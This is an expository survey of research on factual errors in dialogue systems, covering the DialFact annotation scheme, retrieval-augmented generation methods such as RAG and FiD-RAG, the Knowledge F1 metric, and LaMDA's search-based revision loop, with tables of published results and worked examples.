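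Detectors for summaries had the same weakness. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on artificial errors such as swapped entities. The detectors were over 90% accurate on new artificial errors but only about 75% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, they were barely better than chance.

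The models that wrote the BBC summaries often invented new content, while most errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries came from compressing or merging sentences. Entity swaps imitate neither kind of error well. Training on 2,000 human-labeled BBC summaries raised the best detector's accuracy on BBC summaries to 78.7%. But the best detector trained this way reached only 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so human labels from one task may not be enough for another.

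Current models also detect artificial errors more easily than real ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) altered names, dates, numbers and other words in Japanese newspaper articles to imitate mistakes from published corrections. Without access to outside evidence, GPT-5.4 located the altered words with an F1 of 52.0%, but its F1 on 147 real mistakes was 16.9%. Journalists, not language models, had made the real mistakes, but the gap was even larger for errors in machine-written image captions. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 on inserted errors and 0.07 on real ones. The models ranked similarly on both kinds, so artificial errors can still show which detector is better, even if they exaggerate its performance.

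More varied artificial errors may transfer better. *MiniCheck* (2024) takes claims that people or models wrote naturally and uses a language model to generate documents that do or do not support them. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert many types of error into human reviews of scientific papers. A detector trained only on these found all 20 genuine errors that experts had marked in real reviews, though with so few cases its true detection rate could be as low as about 83%. Its false-positive rate was 22.1%, so if 5% of the texts it checked contained an error, about four out of five of its warnings would be false alarms.

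## DialFact: annotators who search Wikipedia for evidence

*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) let annotators search Wikipedia, whereas the Amazon annotators had only a supplied passage. The DialFact annotators also had to select the sentences that supported their verdict.

DialFact contains 22,245 claims. A "claim" here is the last reply in a conversation, and it can be several sentences long. People wrote some of the claims and software generated the others, based on conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Each claim gets one of three labels, which go back to the FEVER collection of stand-alone claims:

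- Supported: the evidence shows that the claim is true.
- Refuted: the evidence shows that the claim is false, even if only a small part of it is wrong.
- Not enough information: the evidence settles the matter neither way. Claims with nothing to check, such as personal remarks, also get this label.

### Labelling one claim

In one of the conversations, a speaker places Ireland in the "north Pacific" but refers to it only as "it". An annotator would label the claim in four steps:

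1. Decide whether there is anything to check. Ireland's location is a matter of fact, so the claim is verifiable.
2. Select evidence. The annotator reads the conversation, works out that "it" means Ireland, and looks through the supplied Wikipedia sentences for one about where Ireland is.
3. Search if necessary. If the supplied sentences only cover Ireland's history or population, the annotator looks up the article on Ireland, which describes it as an island in the North Atlantic.
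4. Choose a label. Ireland can't be in both oceans, so the claim is refuted, even if everything else in the reply is right.

Annotators have to work out what "it" means because a search for the claim's own words would probably lead to islands in the Pacific. Another DialFact claim gives a date for Elvis Presley's death but refers to him as "he". If the conversation had also mentioned Presley's father, an annotator could have taken "he" to mean the father, looked up the wrong date and rejected a correct claim. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) found that 42.1% of DialFact's claims contain at least one pronoun.

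Unlike the yes-or-no labels of 2020, DialFact's labels include a third option for when annotators find no evidence for or against a claim. Other people can check a verdict by reading the sentences the annotators selected as evidence.

### Quality control and agreement

The workers had to pass a qualification test, and 87 took part. They annotated the claims in three rounds, and the majority vote decided the label.

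Krippendorff's alpha for the three labels was 0.68 for written claims and 0.58 for generated ones. Written claims are probably easier to label because their writers usually mean them to be clearly true or false, while generated text can be vague or confused. Amazon's crowd workers had agreed far less, although they did not have to search for anything. The qualification test may explain part of this difference, but the two groups also judged different texts.

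Agreement was lowest, at 0.49, on whether a claim is checkable at all. If a speaker calls Guns N' Roses the greatest rock band of all time, one annotator might treat this as a matter of taste. Another might treat it as a factual claim, because it is phrased like one and sales figures or critics' polls seem relevant. A statement that the band comes from Los Angeles is clearly checkable.

This disagreement often makes no difference to the final label. An annotator who considers the Guns N' Roses claim an opinion and one who looks for evidence but finds nothing decisive will both choose "not enough information". But the disagreement does affect error rates calculated only over checkable claims, because it changes the denominator.

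### Separating opinions from missing evidence

Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, tried to make the decision easier with a flowchart. They split wizards' replies into sentences and had three crowd workers answer up to three questions about each one. Under the flowchart, a sentence needs a fact-check only if it does more than express agreement, disagreement or feedback, provides new information, and is at least partly based on something other than the speaker's own opinions, experiences or feelings.

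All three workers chose the same outcome for 60.0% of the sentences, and two of the three agreed on another 36.9%. Fleiss' kappa was roughly 0.58 across the four possible outcomes, so workers often disagreed even though they had a flowchart and judged one sentence at a time. In one borderline sentence, a speaker says their back pain usually improves within a few weeks if they take it easy. Its final label is personal experience, but the sentence also resembles a medical claim that one could look up.

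Of the 1,317 sentences that at least two workers agreed on, about 40% contained objective information and needed checking. In DialFact, the rest of these sentences would all be labelled "not enough information", the same label used for factual claims for which nobody found evidence.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a combined label is not very informative, and separates opinions from claims that lack evidence. Three trained annotators labelled 888 single claims taken from dialogue replies. They classed 227 as opinions or other subjective content, 213 as lacking evidence and only 8 as contradicted by the evidence. A combined label would have covered the first two groups, and just over half of its claims would have been subjective.

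Their alpha was 0.832, much higher than DialFact's. However, the annotators compared each claim with a supplied document and did not have to search for evidence. A language model had also already split the replies into claims, and the alpha covers only claims that the annotators had worded almost identically. The clearer categories may have helped, but they can't explain the whole difference.

Li and colleagues, who adapted DialFact's labels for their own annotators, split the "not enough information" label according to whether common sense could settle the claim. Depending on the test set, 39% to 57% of the statements with this label agreed with common sense, so many of them are probably true.

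Agreement on what to check can be high in other kinds of conversation. *TRILOGUE* (Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn news articles into podcast-style dialogues and to label which turns were worth checking. Human verdicts matched these labels for 95.8% of the English turns, 95.7% of the Kazakh and 85.5% of the Russian. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and facts may be easier to tell from opinions in dialogues based on news than in casual chat.

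### What annotators can miss

An annotator who finds no evidence can't be sure that none exists. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) measured how much evidence their regular annotators missed. For 1% of the claims, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The regular annotators had found only 72.36% of these sentences, but 95.42% of the sentences they selected were also in the experts' set.

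An annotator who misses one relevant sentence may still reach the same verdict from another. But if they miss the only sentence that contradicts a claim, they label a false claim "not enough information". Gupta and colleagues report that their workers sometimes missed refuting evidence, so DialFact probably contains more false claims than its labels show.

Incomplete evidence can also make automatic checkers look worse than they are, because a checker may find a relevant sentence that the annotators overlooked. To address this in the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), annotators judged the additional evidence that the competing systems retrieved, and the organisers added it to the test set.

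The opposite mistake is to treat a failed search as a refutation. Suppose the reply is "Ireland has 400 lighthouses" and the annotator finds no article that gives a number. The right label is "not enough information", because only evidence of a different number would refute the claim. Gupta and colleagues found that workers confused this label with "refuted".

Evidence can also be out of date, or newer than the claim. The population figure in the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversation about Ireland dates from 2011, and the population has since passed 7 million. If a reply gives the old figure without the year, the verdict depends on which version of the article the annotator reads. Gupta and colleagues point out that versions of Wikipedia differ. Park and Zubiaga avoided this problem in their tests by searching a copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, which matches the one used for DialFact. Using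 a fixed copy makes the results repeatable, but the verdicts reflect what Wikipedia contained in 2019.

### How automatic checkers did

DialFact also tests software on the annotators' three tasks: recognising checkable claims, finding evidence and choosing a label. Gupta and colleagues found that software trained on stand-alone claims did poorly on conversations, and that informal language, pronouns and ambiguous search results were particularly difficult.

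Recognising checkable claims is hard for models without suitable training. In the 2024 study with the flowchart, Kamei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 of their sentences, and it correctly classified 88.3% of the other 317. GPT-4 without fine-tuning classified 57.7% correctly, slightly below the 58% that would come from marking every sentence as needing no check.

For finding evidence, the context matters a great deal. Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue*, compared four ways of searching for the Wikipedia articles that contain DialFact's evidence:

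| What the system searches for | Share of the relevant articles found |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 56.9% |
| The claim with its pronouns replaced by names | 67.0% |
| The claim joined to the last two turns, as Gupta and colleagues did | 76.5% |
| The claim, and separately each earlier turn | 81.9% |

The last method takes the ten best articles for the claim and the single best one for each earlier turn. In one example, a speaker says only "Paul" in a conversation about Paul McCartney. The search also returns an article about Pope Paul I, and both articles give a birth year. Chamoun and colleagues therefore ranked sentences partly by how well the source article fitted the whole conversation, which favours sentences from the McCartney article.

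Gupta and colleagues' best checker labeled 51.6% of the claims correctly when it had to find its own evidence. Chamoun and colleagues raised this to 63.6% with better retrieval and a model trained on both stand-alone and conversational claims. But the conversational training lowered the model's score on FEVER's stand-alone claims to 64.9%, compared with 79.8% for a model trained only on FEVER. Claims phrased as questions, such as "Didn't he die in 1969?", remained difficult for the checkers without conversational training.

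### Results since 2025

Park and Zubiaga tested whether replacing pronouns in DialFact's claims helps a system label them correctly. Their system keeps a rewritten claim only if it passes an automatic test of whether it still fits the original claim and the conversation. With the annotators' evidence, the system labeled 63.8% of the claims correctly, up from 62.7% without rewriting. Its accuracy was 35.5% when it used one passage it had retrieved itself.

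In that second test, F1 was about 50% for "not enough information", 15% for refuted claims and 5% for supported ones, so the system probably chose "not enough information" most of the time. Failed searches can't be the only reason, because for factual claims the top passage contained more than half of the annotated evidence. The checker also received a 100-token passage instead of a selected sentence. Park and Zubiaga wanted to isolate the effect of rewriting, not to build the best possible checker, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger one could do.

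Replacing pronouns without the test for accepting a rewritten claim improved retrieval but reduced the F1 for refuted claims from 16% to under 10%. One likely reason is that the software sometimes picks the wrong name. If it replaced "it" with "Hawaii" in the claim about Ireland, the false claim would become true.

In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same three labels to single facts instead of whole replies. They labelled 500 facts from each of two other sets of conversations. Agreement between pairs of annotators was similar to DialFact's, with kappas of 0.615 and 0.633. The best model, GPT-4o, reached an average F1 of 0.75 on one set and 0.86 on the other. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so current models can probably score higher.

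Two of the examples involve the kind of detail that dialogue models get wrong. One response dates the 1963 National Football League draft to 28 November 1962, while the evidence gives 3 December. A version of Llama 3.1 answered "not enough information" because it found no direct evidence against the claim, although the different date is direct evidence against it.

In the other example, a speaker says the Stade de France holds 80,000 people, and the evidence gives its capacity as 80,698. The dataset labels this claim "refuted". Qwen3 gave the same label with one prompt, but when the prompt included worked examples, it treated 80,000 as a reasonable approximation. Many people would also accept 80,000, so a more capable model would not settle this case. Annotators need a rule for how far a number may be rounded before it counts as wrong.

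## Retrieving documents before answering: Facebook's 2021 experiment

A dialogue model can search for information before it replies, as the human wizards did. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), after a method that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They used it mainly to answer single questions. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) adapted it to dialogue in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. Both groups worked largely at Facebook.

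DRD only had to choose from the sentences supplied with each turn, whereas Shuster and colleagues' models had to search all of Wikipedia. Searching is harder for a conversation than for a single question, because the conversation is longer and the speaker often isn't asking for a particular fact.

### Finding the passages

The search system is Dense Passage Retriever, which the Amazon study also used. The collection consists of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. One BERT network converts every passage z into a vector d(z), which is a list of numbers, and another converts the conversation x into a vector q(x) of the same length. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. The passage's weight is then

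p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The software computes the passage vectors in advance, so for each reply it only has to encode the conversation and look up the passages with the highest scores, usually five. The weights of these passages add up to 1. If there were only two passages and their scores differed by 0.41, the weights would be about 0.6 and 0.4, because exp(0.41) is about 1.5.

The generator, the model that writes the reply, receives each passage together with the conversation. In the human evaluation, the generator was BART-Large, a Facebook model with 400 million parameters whose pre-training data included Wikipedia.

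The system learns which passages are useful without anyone labelling them. Fine-tuning makes the human wizard's reply more probable, and it can do this by giving more weight to the passages that made this reply likely. It adjusts the generator and the network that encodes the conversation, but not the passage vectors. On unseen topics, the sentence the wizard had used was among the top five passages 11.1% of the time before this training and 33.7% afterwards. The system still missed it in two thirds of cases, although another passage may contain something equally worth mentioning.

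### Mixing up two footballers

Lewis and colleagues proposed two ways of combining the passages. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the entire reply for each passage and then takes the weighted sum:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

RAG-Token takes the weighted sum anew for every token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_(i−1))

Here y is the reply and y_i is its i-th token. Σ_z sums over the retrieved passages and Π_i multiplies over the tokens. The formulas differ only in the order of these two operations, and that order determines whether one sentence can combine details from different passages.

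Suppose someone asks about Thierry Henry, and the search returns a passage about him with weight 0.6 and one about Michael Owen with weight 0.4. Henry is French and was born in 1977, while Owen is English and was born in 1979. The model has to fill in a nationality and a year of birth. Assume that, given a passage, it always copies that passage's details, whatever it has written so far. If the software then draws replies at random according to their probabilities, the results are:

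| Reply | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| French, 1977 (Henry) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 60% |
| French, 1979 (mixed) | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0% |
| English, 1977 (mixed) | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 0% |
| English, 1979 (Owen) | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 40% |

RAG-Token mixes details about the two players 48% of the time, while RAG-Sequence never does. However, RAG-Sequence is wrong about Henry in 40% of its replies because it gives only Owen's details.

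A real generator takes its earlier words into account. After writing "French", it may be less likely to copy the year from the passage about Owen, so 48% is too high for real models. The decoding method also matters. A system that always picked the most probable token would write "French, 1977" every time in this example. It could still mix the players if the passage about Henry gave no year. If the model then assigned 1977 a probability of only 0.3 from its weights, 1977 would get 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and Owen's 1979 would get 0.4, so the system would describe a Frenchman born in 1979.

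In the human evaluation, Shuster and colleagues found errors in 17.0% of RAG-Token's replies and 9.6% of RAG-Sequence's, as we would expect from the example. However, the difference could be due to chance, since there were only about 100 replies per system, and the researchers did not count how many errors came from mixing.

Combining passages can also help, though it is risky when the passages are about different people. When Lewis and colleagues had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage mentioned "A Farewell to Arms" and another "The Sun Also Rises", and the clue correctly named both novels. The passages mattered mostly for the first word of each title, and the model could complete the rest from its weights.

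Shuster and colleagues also tested Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. BART has two parts, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. In Fusion-in-Decoder, the encoder processes each passage separately, together with the conversation, and the decoder then has access to all the results at once:

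reply = D( [E(passage 1, conversation); …; E(passage n, conversation)] )

The decoder can therefore compare the passages and, in principle, keep the facts about Henry apart from those about Owen. This formula has no passage weights, so fine-tuning can't improve the search. Shuster and colleagues worked around this by training the search system with RAG first and then using it with Fusion-in-Decoder, a combination they call FiD-RAG.

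### The human evaluation

The annotators were researchers from the laboratory that ran the study. They judged 100 responses per system to *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations about unseen topics, and answered these questions:

- Consistent: does the response "make sense in the context of the conversation", and does it also "make sense in and of itself"?
- Engaging: "Are you engaged by the response? Do you want to continue the conversation?"
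- Some correct knowledge: "Does the response contain some knowledgeable, correct information?"
- Some error: "Is some of the model output factually incorrect? An admixture of ideas?"

For the last two questions, annotators could also answer "unclear". The paper calls a yes to the last question a hallucination, which here mainly means a factual error.

The main results, in percent, were:

| System | Passages | Consistent | Engaging | Some correct knowledge | Some error |
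|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | 0 | 81.8 | 85.5 | 34.1 | 68.2 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 80.2 | 71.2 | 94.9 | 9.6 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 93.2 | 17.0 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 87.0 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 21.5 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 90.1 | 78.0 | 96.1 | 7.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 19.8 |

In the best case, retrieval cut the share of replies with an error from 68.2% to 7.9%. The reduction of over 60% reported in the paper is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 88%. Three other variants of RAG had error rates between 15.6% and 21.0%.

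A reply can count as both knowledgeable and wrong. RAG-Token's two figures add up to 110.2%, so at least about a tenth of its replies contained correct information alongside an error. In the 2020 study, such a reply would have scored zero for correctness. These differences make it risky to compare rates across studies. For example, BART's 68.2% is about twice the 33% of fine-tuned GPT-2 replies that contained knowledge the 2020 annotators did not accept, although the two models are similar in size.

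The annotators saw each response alongside the human wizard's reply, the knowledge the wizard had used and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the response. This made it easier to confirm statements that a retrieval model had copied. Plain BART had no retrieved passage, so true statements it produced from its weights were harder to confirm, and the annotators could probably tell which replies came from it. They were also judging their own laboratory's models, and the paper reports no inter-annotator agreement. These weaknesses could have widened the gap, but they probably don't explain most of the 60-point difference. The smaller differences between the retrieval models are less certain.

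The models made errors more often when they received 25 passages instead of 5. RAG-Token's error rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, which could be chance. FiD-RAG's rose from 7.9% to 19.8%, which is unlikely to be chance, and fewer of its replies contained correct knowledge.

Izacard and Grave had found the opposite for trivia questions and Google searches. Going from 10 to 100 passages raised the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points on one set and 3.5 on the other. A short question usually has one answer, so each extra passage is another chance to find it. A remark such as "I love Thierry Henry" gives the model less guidance about what to look for, and extra passages may mostly be about other players and clubs.

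Training may also play a part. Izacard and Grave's model answered 46.5% of the Google questions correctly when trained and tested with 100 passages, but 37.8% when trained with only 5 and tested with 100. Shuster and colleagues likewise varied the number of passages only after training, so a model trained with more passages might have performed better.

Retrieval made the replies somewhat less engaging. BART without retrieval scored 85.5% for engagingness, compared with 78.0% for FiD-RAG and 71.2% for RAG-Sequence, both using five passages. Shuster and colleagues attribute the lower scores to replies that stick too closely to the retrieved text, and conclude that improving factuality does not seem to reduce conversational ability. This conclusion is reasonable for FiD-RAG, whose drop could be due to chance and whose replies were the most consistent of all, but too generous for RAG-Sequence.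 With 25 passages, engagingness rose by 3 to 5 points and accuracy fell, although this rise could also be due to chance.

### Knowledge F1 and the wrong year

Human evaluation is slow, so Shuster and colleagues also wanted an automatic measure of how well a model uses knowledge. Their Knowledge F1 works like ordinary F1, but compares the model's reply with the Wikipedia text the wizard had relied on instead of with the wizard's own reply:

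Knowledge F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the wizard's source)

On seen topics, BART's Knowledge F1 was 17.7% without retrieval and 26.0% with RAG-Token. Ordinary F1 rose only from 21.0% to 22.5%. The wizards' replies had a Knowledge F1 of 35.9%, while BART reached 61.2% when it was given the wizard's source directly. Scores far above the human level therefore mean that a model copies more than a person would.

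As with ordinary F1, a wrong year counts as only one missing word. Suppose the wizard's source is this invented 20-word sentence: "Thierry Henry, born 17 August 1977, is French and played for Monaco, Juventus, Arsenal and Barcelona before retiring in 2014." Four possible replies would score as follows:

| Reply | Shared words | Knowledge F1 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thierry Henry was born in 1977 and played for Arsenal and Barcelona." | 11 | 68.8% | yes |
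| "Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for Arsenal and Barcelona." | 10 | 62.5% | no |
| "Thierry Henry was born in 1977 and played for Arsenal." | 9 | 60.0% | yes |
| "He won the World Cup in 1998." | 1 | 7.4% | yes |

The wrong year lowers the score by about 6 points. Leaving out Barcelona lowers it more, so the false reply scores higher than a true but shorter one. The last reply is also true, but it states a different fact.

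Knowledge F1 works better for comparing systems than for checking replies. Across the nine systems in the human evaluation, its correlation with the error rate was −0.95, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. A correlation of −1 would mean that the error rate falls in a straight line as the score rises. Much of the correlation's strength comes from plain BART, which has by far the lowest score and the most errors. Among the eight retrieval systems alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.7 to −0.8.

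As the number of retrieved passages rose from 1 to 50, Knowledge F1 on seen topics fell from 28.5% to 18.0% for FiD-RAG and from 27.6% to 23.9% for RAG-Token, but barely changed for RAG-Sequence (27.4% and 27.8%). This fits the idea that extra passages do harm mainly when a model can combine them, although a lower score may also mean that the model chose a different true fact.

Dense Passage Retriever may have done so poorly in the Amazon study partly because it searched with only the last turn of the conversation. When Shuster and colleagues restricted RAG-Token in the same way, its Knowledge F1 dropped from 26.0% to 22.3%. Using a draft of the reply for a second search made little difference, with two versions scoring 25.9% and 26.9%. Google's LaMDA later used searches to check and correct a draft.

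A larger generator did not help either. With RAG-Token, Knowledge F1 fell from 23.9% for the 90-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot to 20.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model predicted the human replies better. Shuster and colleagues suggest that the larger model may rely more on its own fluency and less on the retrieved passages.

### Thierry Henry and the old copy of Wikipedia

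The invented replies above are based on a real case. A speaker in the test set calls Thierry Henry one of their favourite players and asks what the other person thinks. BART without retrieval replied that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. He was born in 1977 and played for France's youth teams. RAG-Token gave the correct year and described him as a French football coach and former player.

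FiD-RAG also gave the right year, but added that Henry "is the current manager of French club Monaco". Henry had that job only from October 2018 to January 2019, so the statement was false when the study appeared in 2021. The researchers explain that he was still the manager when their copy of Wikipedia was made.

That explanation does not fit the copy that Shuster and colleagues name, which Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) date in *KILT* to 1 August 2019, about six months after Henry left. The copy Lewis and colleagues used is from December 2018, when he was still in charge. It contains 21 million passages, the same number that Shuster and colleagues report, so they probably used this older copy, although a page in the newer one could also have been out of date.

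As with Ireland's population, the verdict depends on how recent the annotator's source is. The word "current" makes the reply false, whereas "Henry became Monaco's manager in 2018" would have stayed true.

Lewis and colleagues measured how much the age of the collection matters. They listed 82 political offices, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They then asked the same RAG model who held each office, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other:

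| Copy of Wikipedia | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the document collection updated most of the model's answers without retraining. With the old collection, the model named the right leader for 2018 only 4% of the time. Searching the live web gives a model newer sources, but assistants with web search still make factual errors in 2026.

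## LaMDA: annotators' searches as training data

Google's LaMDA drafted a reply and then searched for evidence about its claims, whereas Facebook's models retrieved passages before writing. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) trained it to do this using the searches and corrections that crowd workers made while checking its replies.

The largest version of LaMDA has 137 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the GPT-2 models in the 2020 study. Its pre-training data contained 1.56 trillion words, and half of the data came from conversations on public forums. The first version of Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, ran on LaMDA.

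### What the workers decided

The workers either chatted with LaMDA or read records of earlier conversations turn by turn. For each of the model's statements, they went through these decisions:

1. Does the statement contain a claim that might need an outside source? "That's a great idea" doesn't.
2. Is the claim about anything other than the character LaMDA is playing? "I baked three cakes last week" concerns only an invented speaker, but Julius Caesar's year of birth is a fact about the world.
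3. Does the claim go beyond simple common sense? If the answer to any of these first three questions was no, the worker marked the statement as good and moved on.
4. Which query would check the claim? The worker typed queries into a search tool, which returned short snippets of text.
5. How should the reply read now? The worker could rewrite it with well-sourced claims, and had to add a link to any web page they relied on.

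Like the DialFact annotators, the LaMDA workers ran searches, but instead of a label they produced a query and a corrected sentence, which a model can learn to imitate. They used the same text interface LaMDA would later use, so their records could serve directly as training examples. Thoppilan and colleagues collected 40,000 turns this way. For another 9,000 turns, workers marked the model's queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect, and the model learned from these marks to rank its candidates.

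### Claims that three workers know

Workers did not look up common knowledge, such as the fact that horses have four legs. A claim counted as common knowledge if three different workers all said they knew it to be true.

This lets through errors that most people share. When Drazen Prelec and colleagues asked a group whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most wrongly said yes, according to Nature Asia; the capital is Harrisburg. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* mentions that most people also believe Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada, although Reno is farther west.

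Suppose a share q of all workers would say they know a false claim to be true. If the three workers are a random sample, the probability that all three say this, leaving the claim unchecked, is q³. That is 0.1% for q = 0.1, 22% for q = 0.6 and 51% for q = 0.8. Requiring all three to agree is stricter than a majority vote, and it should catch most wrong dates and figures, because few people would say they know when Elvis Presley moved to Tennessee. The rule is weakest for claims about well-known places and people.

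Asking workers whether they *know* a claim, rather than just believe it, may not help much. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* describes evidence from several domains that people are more confident in an answer when most others give it too. A shared misconception can therefore feel like knowledge. If workers leave it unchecked, a model trained on their examples learns to leave similar claims unchecked.

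### Draft, query, snippet, revised reply

Fine-tuning on these records taught LaMDA two tasks. The first is to write a query, given the conversation and a draft reply. The second is to write either a revised reply or another query, given the snippet that came back. At run time, the software combines them in a loop:

1. The model writes a draft, which the user doesn't see.
2. It writes a query about something in the draft.
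3. The software sends the query to a set of tools: a calculator, a translator and a search system. They return a list of results.
4. The model receives a result and generates its next output. The first word of that output determines whether the software sends the rest to the tools or to the user.

The loop ends when the model addresses the user. To prevent it from running forever, the researchers capped the number of queries, at four in their main example.

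In a simple case, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The model writes the query "Rafael Nadal's age", the search system returns 35, and the revised reply uses that number. A larger model would not have solved this problem, because his age changes every year. Nadal turned 40 in June 2026, so the revised reply would now be wrong too.

In the other example, a user asks what LaMDA thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft contains praise for them and the claim that Gascoigne was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. The dates don't fit, though the claim sounds plausible. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that Gascoigne did not have a solo exhibition until the early 1970s, while Miró had been active since 1918.

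LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and got a museum's text about Gascoigne's late start as an artist. It then repeated the query and got the second-ranked snippet, also from the museum, about her practice of ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture. In its final reply, LaMDA called the course of her life inspiring, mentioned the flower arranging and linked to the museum's page, but no longer mentioned Miró.

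### Replacing a claim or correcting it

Neither snippet contradicted the claim about Miró. Under DialFact's labels, an annotator with only these two snippets would have had to choose "not enough information". LaMDA dropped the claim because it found no support. That was the right result here, but dropping every unsupported claim would also remove true statements when the search misses the evidence for them.

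By contrast, the reviser that Gao, Dai and colleagues built in *RARR* (2022) writes questions about a draft, searches the web for each one and edits the draft only where the evidence disagrees with it. Given the same two snippets, it would probably have left Miró in. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their system tends to keep claims it can't support, some of which are false. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a later system that searches separately for each fact but also edits only when it finds a conflict.

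Gao and colleagues also tested LaMDA's search stage as a reviser of finished drafts. On answers that LaMDA itself had given in question-and-answer conversations, both systems raised the share of sentences supported by the retrieved evidence to a similar level:

| Reviser | Supported before | Supported after | Original intent fully preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA's search stage | 16.0% | 27.1% | 21.3% |
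| RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

The starting values differ because each system had retrieved its own evidence. On two other sets of drafts, LaMDA preserved the intent 26% and 40% of the time. It had not been trained to preserve drafts, and Gao and colleagues note that changing the intent may matter less in conversation, where many replies are acceptable. Still, the user had asked about Gascoigne's sculptures, and the revised reply no longer gives an opinion of them.

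### Groundedness and informativeness

Thoppilan and colleagues measured how often sources support LaMDA's replies with two numbers that differ only in the denominator:

groundedness = supported replies / replies that make claims about the outside world

informativeness = supported replies / all replies

Take two invented models that each write 100 replies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with claims about the world | 60 | 30 |
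| Of these, supported | 45 | 27 |
| Groundedness | 45/60 = 75% | 27/30 = 90% |
| Informativeness | 45/100 = 45% | 27/100 = 27% |
| Replies with an unsupported claim | 15 | 3 |

Model B is more reliable when it states a fact, but model A gives supported information more often. Friendly remarks lower a model's informativeness score, just as they lowered the correctness scores from 2020.

To score groundedness, raters had to judge whether each reply was "factually correct" and check every claim with a search tool. A reply failed if any claim was wrong. Despite the measure's name, a reply didn't need support from a source that LaMDA had retrieved. The measure is therefore closer to knowledge correctness than to the Amazon study's comparison with a supplied passage.

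A third measure, citation accuracy, is the share of replies linking to their sources among all replies that make claims about the world, leaving out well-known facts. This definition does not require the linked page to support the reply.

### Results

The test used 784 turns from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Three workers rated each reply, and the majority rating was final. LaMDA scored 73.2% for groundedness and 65% for citation accuracy.

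The next table also shows smaller versions and earlier stages of training. "Quality and safety" means fine-tuning, without search, on workers' ratings of how sensible, specific, interesting and safe replies were. The last column is calculated from the two published measures, since informativeness divided by groundedness gives the share of replies that make claims.

| Model | Parameters | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with an unsupported claim |
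|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 2 billion | 45.0% | 29.2% | 36% |
| Pre-trained only | 8 billion | 47.1% | 29.5% | 33% |
| Pre-trained only | 137 billion | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30% |
| Quality and safety | 137 billion | 67.9% | 50.5% | 24% |
| LaMDA, with search | 2 billion | 53.0% | 41.8% | 37% |
| LaMDA, with search | 8 billion | 64.6% | 50.2% | 28% |
| LaMDA, with search | 137 billion | 73.2% | 62.3% | 23% |

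Larger models did better with and without search. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorise more uncommon facts. But the fully trained 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the pre-trained model 17 times its size.

Learning to search accounts for only part of the improvement in groundedness. In the largest model, fine-tuning on quality and safety raised it by 10 points, and learning to search raised it by another 5.3. One possible reason for the first increase is that quality raters were told to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, so this training may have favoured true replies as well as coherent ones.

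After LaMDA learned to search, the share of all its replies that were supported rose from 50.5% to 62.3%. The share with an unsupported claim hardly changed, going from 24% to 23%. LaMDA was making claims about the world more often, and more of its claims were supported.

The researchers also had crowd workers write replies to the same conversations, with and without a search tool. The workers made well-supported claims more often when they could search. LaMDA was more informative than workers without search, but it scored far below workers with search on both groundedness and informativeness. The paper plots the workers' scores but doesn't give the numbers. The researchers warn that the workers may be a weak baseline, since they had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies.

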